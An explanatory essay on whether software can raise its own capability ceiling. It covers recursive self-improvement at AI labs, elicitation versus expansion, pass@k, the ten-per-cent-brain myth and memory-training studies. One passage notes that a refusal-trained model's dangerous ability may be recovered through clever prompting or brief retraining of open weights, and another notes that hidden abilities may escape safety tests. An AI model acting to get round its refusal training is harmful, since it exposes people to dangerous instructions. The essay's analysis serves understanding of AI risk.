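# Can software improve its own intelligence? Reaching full potential and raising the ceiling

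## What it means for software to improve itself

A self-improving program helps produce a better version of itself or of its own work. Most software does not do this. A word processor, for example, gets better when its programmers release a new version. Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems contribute to such improvements in several ways and to different degrees. When each improved version helps make the next, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

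People have long disagreed about how far software can improve itself. One side holds that a program can come to use the abilities its makers built into it more fully but cannot gain new ones, just as tuning an engine makes it run better without adding cylinders. The other side argues that a program able to write programs can also rewrite itself, and that there is no predetermined point at which the rewriting must stop.

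The argument in 2026 is less stark. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is sceptical, and compares a system that feeds only on its own output to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the echoes build into noise. Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any AI feedback on model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same article that a modest form of it has been going on for years,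 because engineers use one generation of models to help write the code behind the next.

### How a language model is made and run

Most of the current argument concerns language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights. It runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this on a vast number of examples. The resulting weights store what the model has learned.

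In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict text drawn largely from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further to do the work they want. They may show it worked examples to imitate or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences. For mathematics and code, they often come from a verifier, such as a program that checks the final answer or runs tests.

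*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a small example, in which a model with 4 billion weights was trained to operate a robot by writing Python code. Each round drew 16 tasks from a pool of 45 and gave the model 8 tries at each, 128 attempts in all. The training program then updated the weights twice, once for each batch of 64 attempts. The algorithm compares every attempt with the other attempts at the same task. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of the eight tries succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training shifts the weights to make what the model wrote in the successful tries more probable and what it wrote in the failed ones less probable. If all eight tries fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task in that round, so with all-or-nothing scores the method needs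 at least an occasional success.

Large models go through many such stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six openly documented models whose pre-training included about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text, so software had produced much of the material before later training began. For the largest model, reinforcement learning produced separate specialists in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and their weights were then merged into one model.

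A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so using the model does not change them. Developers can still improve its answers by letting it use more computation on each one, writing out intermediate steps first. With its o1 model, OpenAI showed in 2024 that this approach could raise scores in mathematics and coding. The *International AI Safety Report* says that earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pre-training, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from later training and from computation at the time of use.

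Developers can also build a better scaffold, the ordinary program that surrounds the model. To fix a bug, for example, the scaffold passes the bug report to the model and fetches any files the model requests. When the model writes a change, the scaffold runs the tests and returns any error messages. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" for a model inside such a loop, but not for the same model called once without one.

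### Four kinds of self-improvement

A model, its weights and its scaffold can each change separately, and "self-improvement" may refer to a change in any of them. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found many terms (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) for methods with very different goals.

The mildest form of self-improvement is revising an answer. In a method called Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. The answer may be better, but the model does not change. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent has not improved unless something reusable in it has changed, even if somebody keeps the revised product. Revision may not improve the answer either. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback,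 and sometimes make a right answer wrong.

Training a model on its own outputs changes it more deeply, because it alters the weights. The STaR method has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, keeps the useful solutions and trains the model on them. The change lasts, and if the kept solutions contain bad reasoning, the model learns that too.

A model can also improve itself by rewriting its scaffold without changing its weights. For example, a coding agent that often submits broken programs might add a rule to its own instructions to run the tests before finishing, and every later run would benefit. More ambitious systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, edit their own agent code.

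Helping to design a successor is the kind of self-improvement that gets the headlines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. By September, according to Fortune, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The same month, *Research acceleration* (2026), from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system.

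Salvaggio reasonably asks what "self" refers to when software helps build its successor. When Claude writes code that engineers use to train the next Claude, the old weights do not improve. The company does, as a system that includes staff, chips and a budget. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the program improved itself, because some count only the weights as the system and others count the whole laboratory.

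### Three questions that people run together

Software self-improvement raises three separate questions: whether a program can exceed its designers, whether it can exceed its own present ceiling (roughly the best it could do as it now stands), and whether each improvement makes the next one easier. People who argue about self-improvement often establish an answer to one of these questions and then assume answers to the others without further argument.

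A pocket calculator shows that the first two are different. It multiplies faster and more accurately than the engineers who designed it, but it never gets better at multiplying. Language models are another example. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. Mythos Preview therefore far exceeded the human benchmark on a task that is part of its makers' own work. But the rise from 3 to 52 is a difference between two models, and the test does not show either of them raising its own ceiling.

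The reverse also happens. A chess program might start with random moves, learn from its games and end up as a decent beginner. It can now win positions that it could not have won with its original weights and any reasonable amount of computation, but its author, a strong club player, still beats it every time.

The question about the next improvement needs slightly more apparatus. Liu and colleagues write one step of improvement as

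*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; Φₖ)

where *X*ₖ is the thing under improvement at version *k*, Φₖ is the feedback on how well it does, and *I*ₖ is the "improver", the machinery that proposes changes, tests them and keeps the good ones. Whether a program exceeds its ceiling is a question about *X*. Whether improvement gets easier is largely a question about *I*, and *X* can rise for many rounds while *I* stays the same. Suppose a laboratory applies one fixed training recipe ten times and gets a better model each time, but every round needs twice the computation of the one before. The progress is real, and each step is harder than the last.

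Software that beats people at AI research has not necessarily improved itself. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The next Claude gained little from the work.

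Agents have done much worse where no score guided them. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could engineer an experiment, but they did not respond to feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio takes this as evidence against imminent recursive self-improvement. The finding is relevant to the improver because part of its work is choosing what to try next. Anthropic concedes that people are still better at choosing goals, but argues that AI development would speed up anyway, because most progress comes from routine cycles of building, testing and fixing, which Claude can increasingly do. Salvaggio and Anthropic can both be right, since a laboratory may get faster with people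 directing it even if the model alone could not keep the process going for a month.

### Why the answers matter for catastrophic risk

AI systems that surpass human experts could do damage that no expert could, or do the damage experts can do on a larger scale. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to defend important systems, and attackers would value the same skill.

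How fast such abilities arrive depends heavily on whether improvements make further improvements easier. If they do, each generation leaves less time to test new abilities and prepare for them. The closest outside look at this so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Hardly anyone outside would notice a pace of 1.1 times, whereas 2.9 times would fit nearly three years of earlier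 progress into one.

How easily people notice a gain in ability depends on its source. If a model has abilities that nobody has yet drawn out, a dangerous one may be present in a system that has already passed its safety tests. It could appear when somebody writes a better scaffold or pays for more computation, without a new training run that would alert people to the change. The problem is worst for models whose weights are public because developers cannot recall them, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out.

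A gain that requires new training at least leaves evidence in chip use, spending and staff time, but most of that evidence is held inside companies. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a judgement it published in November.

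## Performance, potential and ceiling

A system's actual performance is how well it does a task as people currently run it. Its ceiling is the best performance it can reach within a stated budget without changing the parts named as fixed. A system whose actual performance equals its ceiling has reached its full potential, but most systems fall short of it. Suppose a language model answers 40% of the questions on a mathematics test when given only the question, and 70% when the prompt asks for written working and the scaffold makes it check each answer once. If no other prompt or scaffold does better within the same budget, the ceiling is 70%, and the model's performance when given only the question is 30 percentage points below it.

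Elicitation brings actual performance closer to the ceiling, as the better prompt did. Expansion changes the system so that the ceiling rises, as it would if developers retrained the model and the best prompt then got 85%. Let *C*(*F*, *B*) be the best performance possible with fixed parts *F* and budget *B*, and let *P* be actual performance, so that *P* ≤ *C*(*F*, *B*). Elicitation raises *P* towards *C*(*F*, *B*), while expansion replaces *F* with some *F*′ for which *C*(*F*′, *B*) > *C*(*F*, *B*). The capability frontier is the boundary between the tasks a system can do at its ceiling and those it cannot. A change can push this frontier outwards for one kind of task and pull it back for another.

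Testers cannot observe a ceiling directly, because it is the system's best performance across every permitted way of using it, and they try only some of those ways. A good result proves that the ceiling is at least that high, but bad results don't set an upper limit, because testers may have missed a better way to use the system. Expansion is therefore harder to demonstrate than elicitation, since it requires showing that the old system could not have done the task under any permitted way of using it.

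### What a ceiling depends on

A system's ceiling depends on what is held fixed. If the prompt, the scaffold and the random choices all stay fixed, the ceiling is whatever the system does now, and there is nothing to elicit. The ceiling is higher if the prompt can change, and higher still if the weights can change too. Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse questions about making explosives. If a clever prompt still gets the instructions out, the ability lies under the model's ceiling with the weights fixed. If every prompt fails but an hour of retraining brings the answers back, only people who can change the weights can reach the ability. Anyone who has downloaded the model can do this, but users of a chat service can't.

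Philosophers discuss a similar problem about people. On a traditional account, a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives Keith Lehrer's counterexample of someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, who would take one if they chose to but cannot bring themselves to choose it. It is hard to say whether this person is "able" to take the sweet, or whether the refusing model is "able" to explain explosives. Naming the parts that may change gives testers a question they can investigate instead.

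The budget is another choice. It can limit attempts, words written, time, money or tool use, and it should also include any effort spent searching for a good prompt.

Finally, we have to choose a system boundary, which separates the system from the help it receives. It may enclose the weights alone, the weights with their scaffold and tools, or a whole laboratory. Suppose a scaffold breaks a hard question into four easier ones and passes them to the model. If the boundary encloses only the weights, the four easier questions came from outside, but if it also encloses the scaffold, the system simplified the hard question itself and that work comes out of its budget.

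### Aristotle's three knowers

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguished between gaining an ability and using it by separating three senses in which someone may be "a knower". A person who has never studied grammar is a knower in the sense that human beings can learn it. A person who has studied grammar is a knower in the sense that they can use the knowledge at will, if nothing prevents it. A person who is now recognising a letter as an A is a knower in the fullest sense.

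An untaught person becomes a grammarian through instruction, which Aristotle describes as a repeated change from one state to its opposite. A grammarian who starts to read only goes from having the knowledge to using it. Aristotle thought it absurd to say that building a house alters the builder.

The grammarian's step from having knowledge to using it is elicitation. Learning grammar counts as expansion if we hold the person's present knowledge fixed and give them an afternoon, but if we hold only their human nature fixed and allow three years of lessons, grammar was under their ceiling from the start. Aristotle's text allows both descriptions. Bowin (2012), in *Aristotle on ‘First Transitions’ in De Anima II 5*, points out that Aristotle hesitated to class learning as an ordinary alteration. When something cold warms up, the heat destroys the cold, but when somebody learns, the capacity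 to know survives and is fulfilled. Scholars disagree about how to reconcile this with Aristotle's remark about opposites. Bowin's solution, drawing on the sixth-century commentator Philoponus, is that a pupil with no opinion on a subject, unlike one with a false opinion, holds nothing contrary to knowledge for the lessons to destroy. On that reading, learning can be both a real change and the realisation of something already there. The same is true of a program that learns, so anyone who speaks of its "potential" needs to specify whether the budget includes time for learning.

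### Once in a thousand and once in a billion

A budget of attempts shows most clearly how much depends on the budget. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 tries on average, and that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails 1,000 times in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* tries pass@k. For a success rate *p* on each try,

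pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a success rate of one in a billion, 1,000 tries have only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct answer. Raising that chance to 63% would take a billion tries, or about 1,900 years at one try a minute.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
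| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

Suppose that further training lifts a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. A researcher who allows ten tries sees pass@k rise from 1% to 99.9%, and can reasonably conclude that training raised the ceiling. Another who allows 10,000 tries sees the model succeed almost every time both before and after training, and concludes that training made an existing ability more reliable. They agree on every fact about the model and differ only in how many tries they allow. If the success rate had started at one in a billion, both would say that training raised the ceiling, but a researcher who allowed a trillion tries would not.

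Anyone relying on pass@k also assumes that something can pick out the right answer. A proof checker can do that for a formal proof. Nothing comparable exists for a legal opinion, so one good answer among 999 bad ones may be useless. When the system has to deliver a single answer, the budget should include the resources used to choose it as well.

In practice researchers do not know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use the standard formula. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, then

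pass@k = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of different groups of *k* attempts that one can pick from *n*. The result is the share of those groups that contain at least one success. With ten attempts, two successes and *k* = 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain no success, so pass@5 is about 78%.

Zhai and colleagues define a model's "capability boundary" as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts, but they measure it with 64 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries on average is inside the boundary by definition, yet the model has a 94% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Sixty-four failures in a row are good evidence only that the success rate is below about 5%.

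### Why mere possibility is too weak

Allowing unlimited attempts instead of 64 would make this a worse test of ability. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the usual formula never makes that probability exactly zero. Unless the sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, the model therefore has some chance of writing nearly any text, including a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. So does a program that picks tokens completely at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing any particular 100-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. If a non-zero chance were enough for an ability, this program would have every ability that can be expressed in text, and no training could expand what a model can do.

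People do not use the word "able" like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime but still lacks the ability to do it. On Romy Jaster's "success view", in the same article, a person has an ability only if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to.

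*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) does something similar for language models. It sorts problems by the model's chance of success within a computing budget, using two thresholds. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and reliable above the higher one. Results in between are unpredictable. The higher threshold is meant to exclude lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time on one try and 94% of the time within ten. Even reliable success can mislead if the model saw the answer during training. A common check is whether the model's answer changes when the numbers in the question are changed, and stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

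The right threshold depends on the purpose. A hospital would not accept a diagnostic program that is right one time in ten, but a burglar would gladly use a lock-picking program that works that often, because failed attempts have few consequences.

### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, replace bare possibility with "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within finite budgets. They call training "elicitation" if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and "creation", their word for expansion, if it changes the set.

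They picture the model's behaviours as a landscape. The model readily produces behaviours in a basin during ordinary use. Behaviours in the tail are rare on a single try but turn up over many samples. Others lie behind a barrier, because reaching them takes a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It will write the whole proof once in ten billion tries on average. If a checker tests each step and lets the model retry until that step is right, the model needs an average of about 100 attempts at single steps. Still other behaviours, beyond all the barriers, have zero probability, and the model needs new information, new tools or a different kind of training to produce them.

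Li and Liu also use a formula that shows how reinforcement learning moves behaviours around this landscape. Developers often reward good answers while penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. If *p*₀(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, *R*(*y*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of such training gives each answer a probability proportional to

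*p*₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its old one times a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a right answer that starts at 1 in 1,000 becomes as likely as all the wrong ones combined when 1/β is about 6.9. For one that starts at 1 in a billion, 1/β must be about 20.7. In theory, an answer that is a million times rarer needs a 1/β only three times as large.

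Actual training is much more limited, because it needs an occasional success to learn from. With eight tries per problem, as in the robot-programming example, a problem with a 1-in-1,000 success rate yields at least one success in about 0.8% of rounds. At one in a billion, the program would almost certainly never produce one. Li and Liu conclude that a training method's name does not determine whether it elicits or expands. A model that imitates a stronger model's worked solutions may gain behaviours it would never have produced alone, while reinforcement learning with a heavy penalty may only make existing behaviours more or less likely.

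Accessible support has no agreed measure. Li and Liu call it a diagnostic concept, and they accept that basins, tails and barriers vary with the model, the sampling method, the signal used to judge success and the computing budget. The step-checked proof is hard to classify under any such scheme. Adding the checker counts as expansion if the scaffold is fixed, but if the scaffold can vary, checking each step was always a permitted way to use the model, and the proof was already under the model's ceiling.

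### Grasp

Reporting performance at every work budget avoids arguments about which budget is right. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a system's "grasp" as the performance it can attain across work budgets with a fixed allowance of information. Work is whatever computation the evaluator decides to count. A system's profile plots the least work needed to reach each level of performance. Giving the same model more computation moves it along its profile, whereas training can change the profile itself. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means doing a large amount of work.

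The information a program receives needs a limit because a hint can replace work. In Sunehag's example, a program looks for a secret string of zeros and ones by testing every possibility in order. If the string has 20 digits and comes last, the program makes 1,048,576 tests. Each revealed digit halves that number, so revealing ten digits reduces it to 1,024 and revealing all twenty reduces it to one, without making the program any better at searching.

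Sunehag also shows how a program can change its profile without storing any answers. The example is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with a sum of 2 counting as 0. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But most of the starting cells' contributions cancel out, and when the number of steps is a power of two, the answer is the sum of only two starting cells, the cell itself and the one 1,024 places to its right. A program that uses this shortcut only has to move along the row, which takes roughly 1,000 operations. The profile shows that replacing the simulator with the shortcut raises the ceiling at a budget of 10,000 operations but not at a million, where both programs get the answer.

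Two profiles can cross. For example, one chess engine may play better than another when both have a second per move but worse when both have an hour, and then neither has the better grasp overall. Profiles also take a lot of effort to measure. For language models, people usually plot scores against tokens or money, which only approximate the work.

Grasp and accessible support can lead to different verdicts on the same training. Sunehag compares two versions of a model, one that succeeds on 1 try in 10 and one that succeeds on 2 tries in 5. To be at least 90% sure of a success, the weaker version needs 22 attempts and the stronger one needs 5. (The number of attempts is log(1 − 0.9) divided by log(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is the chance of success on each try.) Both versions can produce the same right answers, so the training counts as elicitation by Li and Liu's test. Sunehag counts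 it as a real reduction in the work needed for reliable success. If a user can make at most ten attempts and needs 90% reliability, only the stronger version is good enough, so the training has raised that user's ceiling.

### A calculator, a search tool, a faster computer and a notebook

Someone who can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in ten seconds can do it with a calculator, though nothing in their head has changed. Whether the calculator has raised the ceiling depends on where the boundary is drawn. It has if the boundary includes both person and calculator, but not if it includes only the person, because the calculator is then outside help. Philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. The calculator adds only to the wide ones. The time limit also matters, since most adults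 could do the same multiplication with a pencil in an hour.

Like the calculator, a search tool leaves a language model's weights unchanged, but it also supplies facts that no amount of extra thinking would produce. A model whose training data ended in March can only guess who won a football match in June. Zhai and colleagues therefore limit rounds of tool use as well as attempts. In one of their examples, the model must find the nationality of a film's director. It has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so with one search per attempt, extra attempts do not help unless the model already knows part of the answer.

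Having a tool also differs from knowing how to use it. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court still has the general ability to serve and lacks only the opportunity. Similarly, a model that has learned to write good search queries has the ability to search but lacks the opportunity until somebody connects it to a search engine. A model that never learned to write good queries gains little from the connection. Training it to write them raises the ceiling of the model and search engine together.

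Moving a program to a computer twice as fast does not change the program. Its ceiling stays the same if the budget is measured in operations, but can rise if the budget is measured in hours. A model that had time for 500 tries at our 1-in-1,000 problem had a 39% chance of solving it, and with time for 1,000 tries it has a 63% chance. In Sunehag's terms, it has moved along its old profile. An improvement in the program itself would show up even on the old computer.

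Saved notes are the hardest case, because the system produces them itself. A coding agent might spend half an hour discovering how to run a project's tests, then write the command in a file. On the next task it reads the file and finishes within a 20-minute limit it would otherwise have missed. If the file is part of the system, the agent's state has changed and its ceiling at 20 minutes has risen, although its weights are the same. If a person had pasted the command into the prompt, it would have been a hint. Sunehag's test is to remove the notes, keep everything else the same and run the task again. If the agent still finishes in time, the notes were not responsible. Testing the agent on new tasks is also useful, because a note that records the answer to one test question will raise the score on that question but may not help with anything else.

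Whether the agent raised its own ceiling again depends on what stays fixed. If the file's contents are fixed, the agent with an empty file and the agent with a full one are different systems, and the second has a higher ceiling. If only the original program is fixed and the budget covers 100 tasks in a row, the agent's best possible performance on the last task already includes the benefit of anything it could have written down earlier. If the budget is unlimited, everything the program ever learns counts as potential it had at the start. "Software cannot exceed its ceiling" is then true by definition and does not help predict what the program will be able to do next year.

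## Human learning and the claim that we use ten per cent of the brain

Many people believe that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. If they were right, everyone would perform far below their ceiling, and self-improvement would mean using the rest. The Psychologist's *Great myths of the brain* describes a Brazilian survey in which 59% of college-educated respondents accepted the claim, as did 6% (about two people) of a comparison group of 35 neuroscientists. About half of schoolteachers in several countries accept it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Myth*.

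The ten per cent claim distorts a more reasonable one. In *The Energies of Men* (1907), the American psychologist William James argued that people use "only a small part" of their mental and physical resources, and that habit keeps most of them well below their ceiling. For example, a walker who pushes on through tiredness often gets a second wind. A villager who moves to a city finds the pace monstrous at first, but keeps up with it after a year or two. James also thought there were limits, writing that "the trees don't grow into the sky". He was writing about energy and will, not brain tissue, and gave no percentage.

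The ten per cent figure came after James. In *Do we really use only 10 percent of our brains?*, Beyerstein reports that he looked for it in James's work and never found it. The *World Almanac* for 1929 told readers that they used about ten per cent of their brain power, and in 1936 the journalist Lowell Thomas attributed the figure to James in the preface to Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Thomas wrote of "latent mental ability", which is close to what James meant. Others turned the idea into a claim about the brain. By 1999, according to *Brain Power*, an airline was joking in its advertising that its passengers used considerably more than 10%.

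Brain injuries provide the most direct evidence against the claim. Beyerstein, a neuroscientist, reports that there seems to be no area that a stroke or a blow can destroy without some loss of function. If nine-tenths of the brain did nothing, a small stroke in a random place would usually be harmless. Surgeons who apply tiny currents to the brains of conscious patients have found no dormant areas either, and neither have researchers using scanners and electrodes. Beyerstein also argues that natural selection would be unlikely to preserve a mostly idle brain, because the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy but makes up only about 2% of an adult's weight. This argument is less direct than the evidence from injuries, because it shows only that waste on that scale would be surprising.

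James could have accepted all of this. A child who adds by counting on their fingers isn't leaving nine-tenths of their brain idle, but will still add better after learning to add in columns.

### Why most neurons are quiet

It is true that only a small share of the brain's neurons fire strongly at any moment. A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and every spike costs energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated how many spikes the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can afford. Its glucose consumption implies that it produces about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, every minute. About half of this fuel pumps charged particles across cell membranes, and most of that pumping only keeps resting cells ready to fire. Roughly 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute remain for the pumping that spikes require. Each spike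 uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ of them, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so the average neuron can afford

3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

or about one spike every six seconds. A neuron that is sending a strong signal fires about 50 times a second. Dividing 50 by 0.16 gives Lennie's result that the cortex can support strong signals from only 1 neuron in 312 at once, even if all the others are silent. Lennie scaled up some of the costs from measurements in rats, so the exact figure is uncertain. With assumptions chosen to make spikes cheap, the average rises to 0.94 spikes per second, which would support about 1 neuron in 53.

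Different tasks need different neurons, and the brain shifts energy between regions as the task changes, so the quiet neurons are not spare capacity. The brain also could not run all its neurons at full strength at once. Lennie estimates that if every neuron in the cortex averaged 13 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

A brain with every neuron firing would not be cleverer either, because part of a signal's meaning depends on which neurons are silent. A group of 1,000 neurons can form about 166 million different patterns with exactly 3 firing, but only one with all 1,000 firing. Five hundred active neurons could form far more patterns than three, but would need about 167 times as many spikes. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, predicted that brains would keep 15% or fewer of their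 neurons active at once, which saves energy and gets more computing power from a fixed number of neurons.

Some language models also use only a small part of their weights at a time. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token. In most layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one more expert always runs.

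The next token may go to different experts, so the 94.5% of this model that is idle for one token is not intelligence held in reserve. If the router chose at random, the chance that a particular expert went unused for 200 tokens in a row would be (248/256)²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Real routers do not choose at random, but developers train them to spread the work across experts. Switching on every expert at once would probably make the answers worse, because the model was trained with only a few active at a time.

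A "dense" model, by contrast, uses all its weights on every token, but a poor prompt can still leave it performing far below its ceiling. Knowing the fraction of weights in use helps engineers work out how much compute each token takes, but to find unused ability they have to look for better ways of using the model.

### Testing the limits of memory

The same is true of people. From the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Baltes and colleagues in Berlin used a method they called "testing the limits". They measured a person's baseline performance, then gave instruction and extensive practice to see how much it could improve. They called this potential for improvement "reserve capacity".

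Kliegl, Smith and Baltes (1989), in *Testing-the-limits and the study of adult age differences in cognitive plasticity*, taught younger and older adults an ancient memory technique, the method of loci. The learner memorises a route past familiar landmarks and links each word on a list to the next landmark with a mental picture. If the third landmark is a church and the third word is "trout", the learner might picture a trout ringing the church bell. To recall the list, the learner imagines walking the route again. After training, both age groups remembered several times as many words as before.

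Baltes and Kliegl (1992), in *Further Testing of Limits of Cognitive Plasticity*, tested whether the older group would catch up with more practice. They brought back 35 of the original 37 people, 16 aged 20 to 30 and 19 aged 66 to 80. Including the earlier work, each person attended 38 one-hour sessions over 16 months and tried to form 4,380 mental pictures. Each list had 30 words, and a word counted only if the person recalled it in the right position. The researchers sped up the words when learners did well and, in the later sessions, slowed them down again when learners struggled.

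People usually recall fewer than ten words from such a list. After two sessions of instruction, and with 15 or 20 seconds to study each word, the younger adults recalled 23.6 on average and the older adults 13.3. Further practice did not close the gap. At the end of the programme the older adults averaged 14.3 words across a range of speeds, while the younger adults had averaged 17.0 in their first two tests after instruction. No older adult reached the younger group's average, even though the older group had a higher average IQ (125 against 118).

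As with Aristotle's grammarian, the lessons raised the ceiling if the budget excludes teaching, but they elicited an existing ability if it includes all 38 hours of lessons.

The older adults made little progress in the second half of the training, even with smaller steps and more individual pacing. This is good evidence that they were near a limit for this kind of training. Baltes and Kliegl added that such evidence is "never final", because longer practice, a new treatment or more than ten minutes to recall the words might have produced a better result.

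Singer, Lindenberger and Baltes (2003), in *Plasticity of Memory for New Learning in Very Old Age*, separated the effect of being taught the technique from the effect of practising it. They tested 96 people aged 75 to 101 before instruction, after instruction, and after four practice sessions. The practice lists grew by a word each time someone recalled a whole list without error, and shrank by a word when someone scored below 75% twice in a row. Instruction produced a modest gain, but most of the group did not improve further with practice. Testing recall only before and after the whole course would have shown the total gain without separating the two effects.

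### How far a gain spreads

A better score on one task may reflect improved general ability or only more skill at that task. Researchers usually find out which by testing people on tasks they have not practised.

*On the Range of Cognitive Plasticity in Old Age* (Baltes and Lindenberger, 1988) reviews fifteen years of such work. In one experiment, 30 older adults took the same two reasoning tests eight times in about a month, without teaching or feedback. Their scores rose by more than one standard deviation, which is 15 points on the usual IQ scale. They were evidently capable of much more than their first scores suggested.

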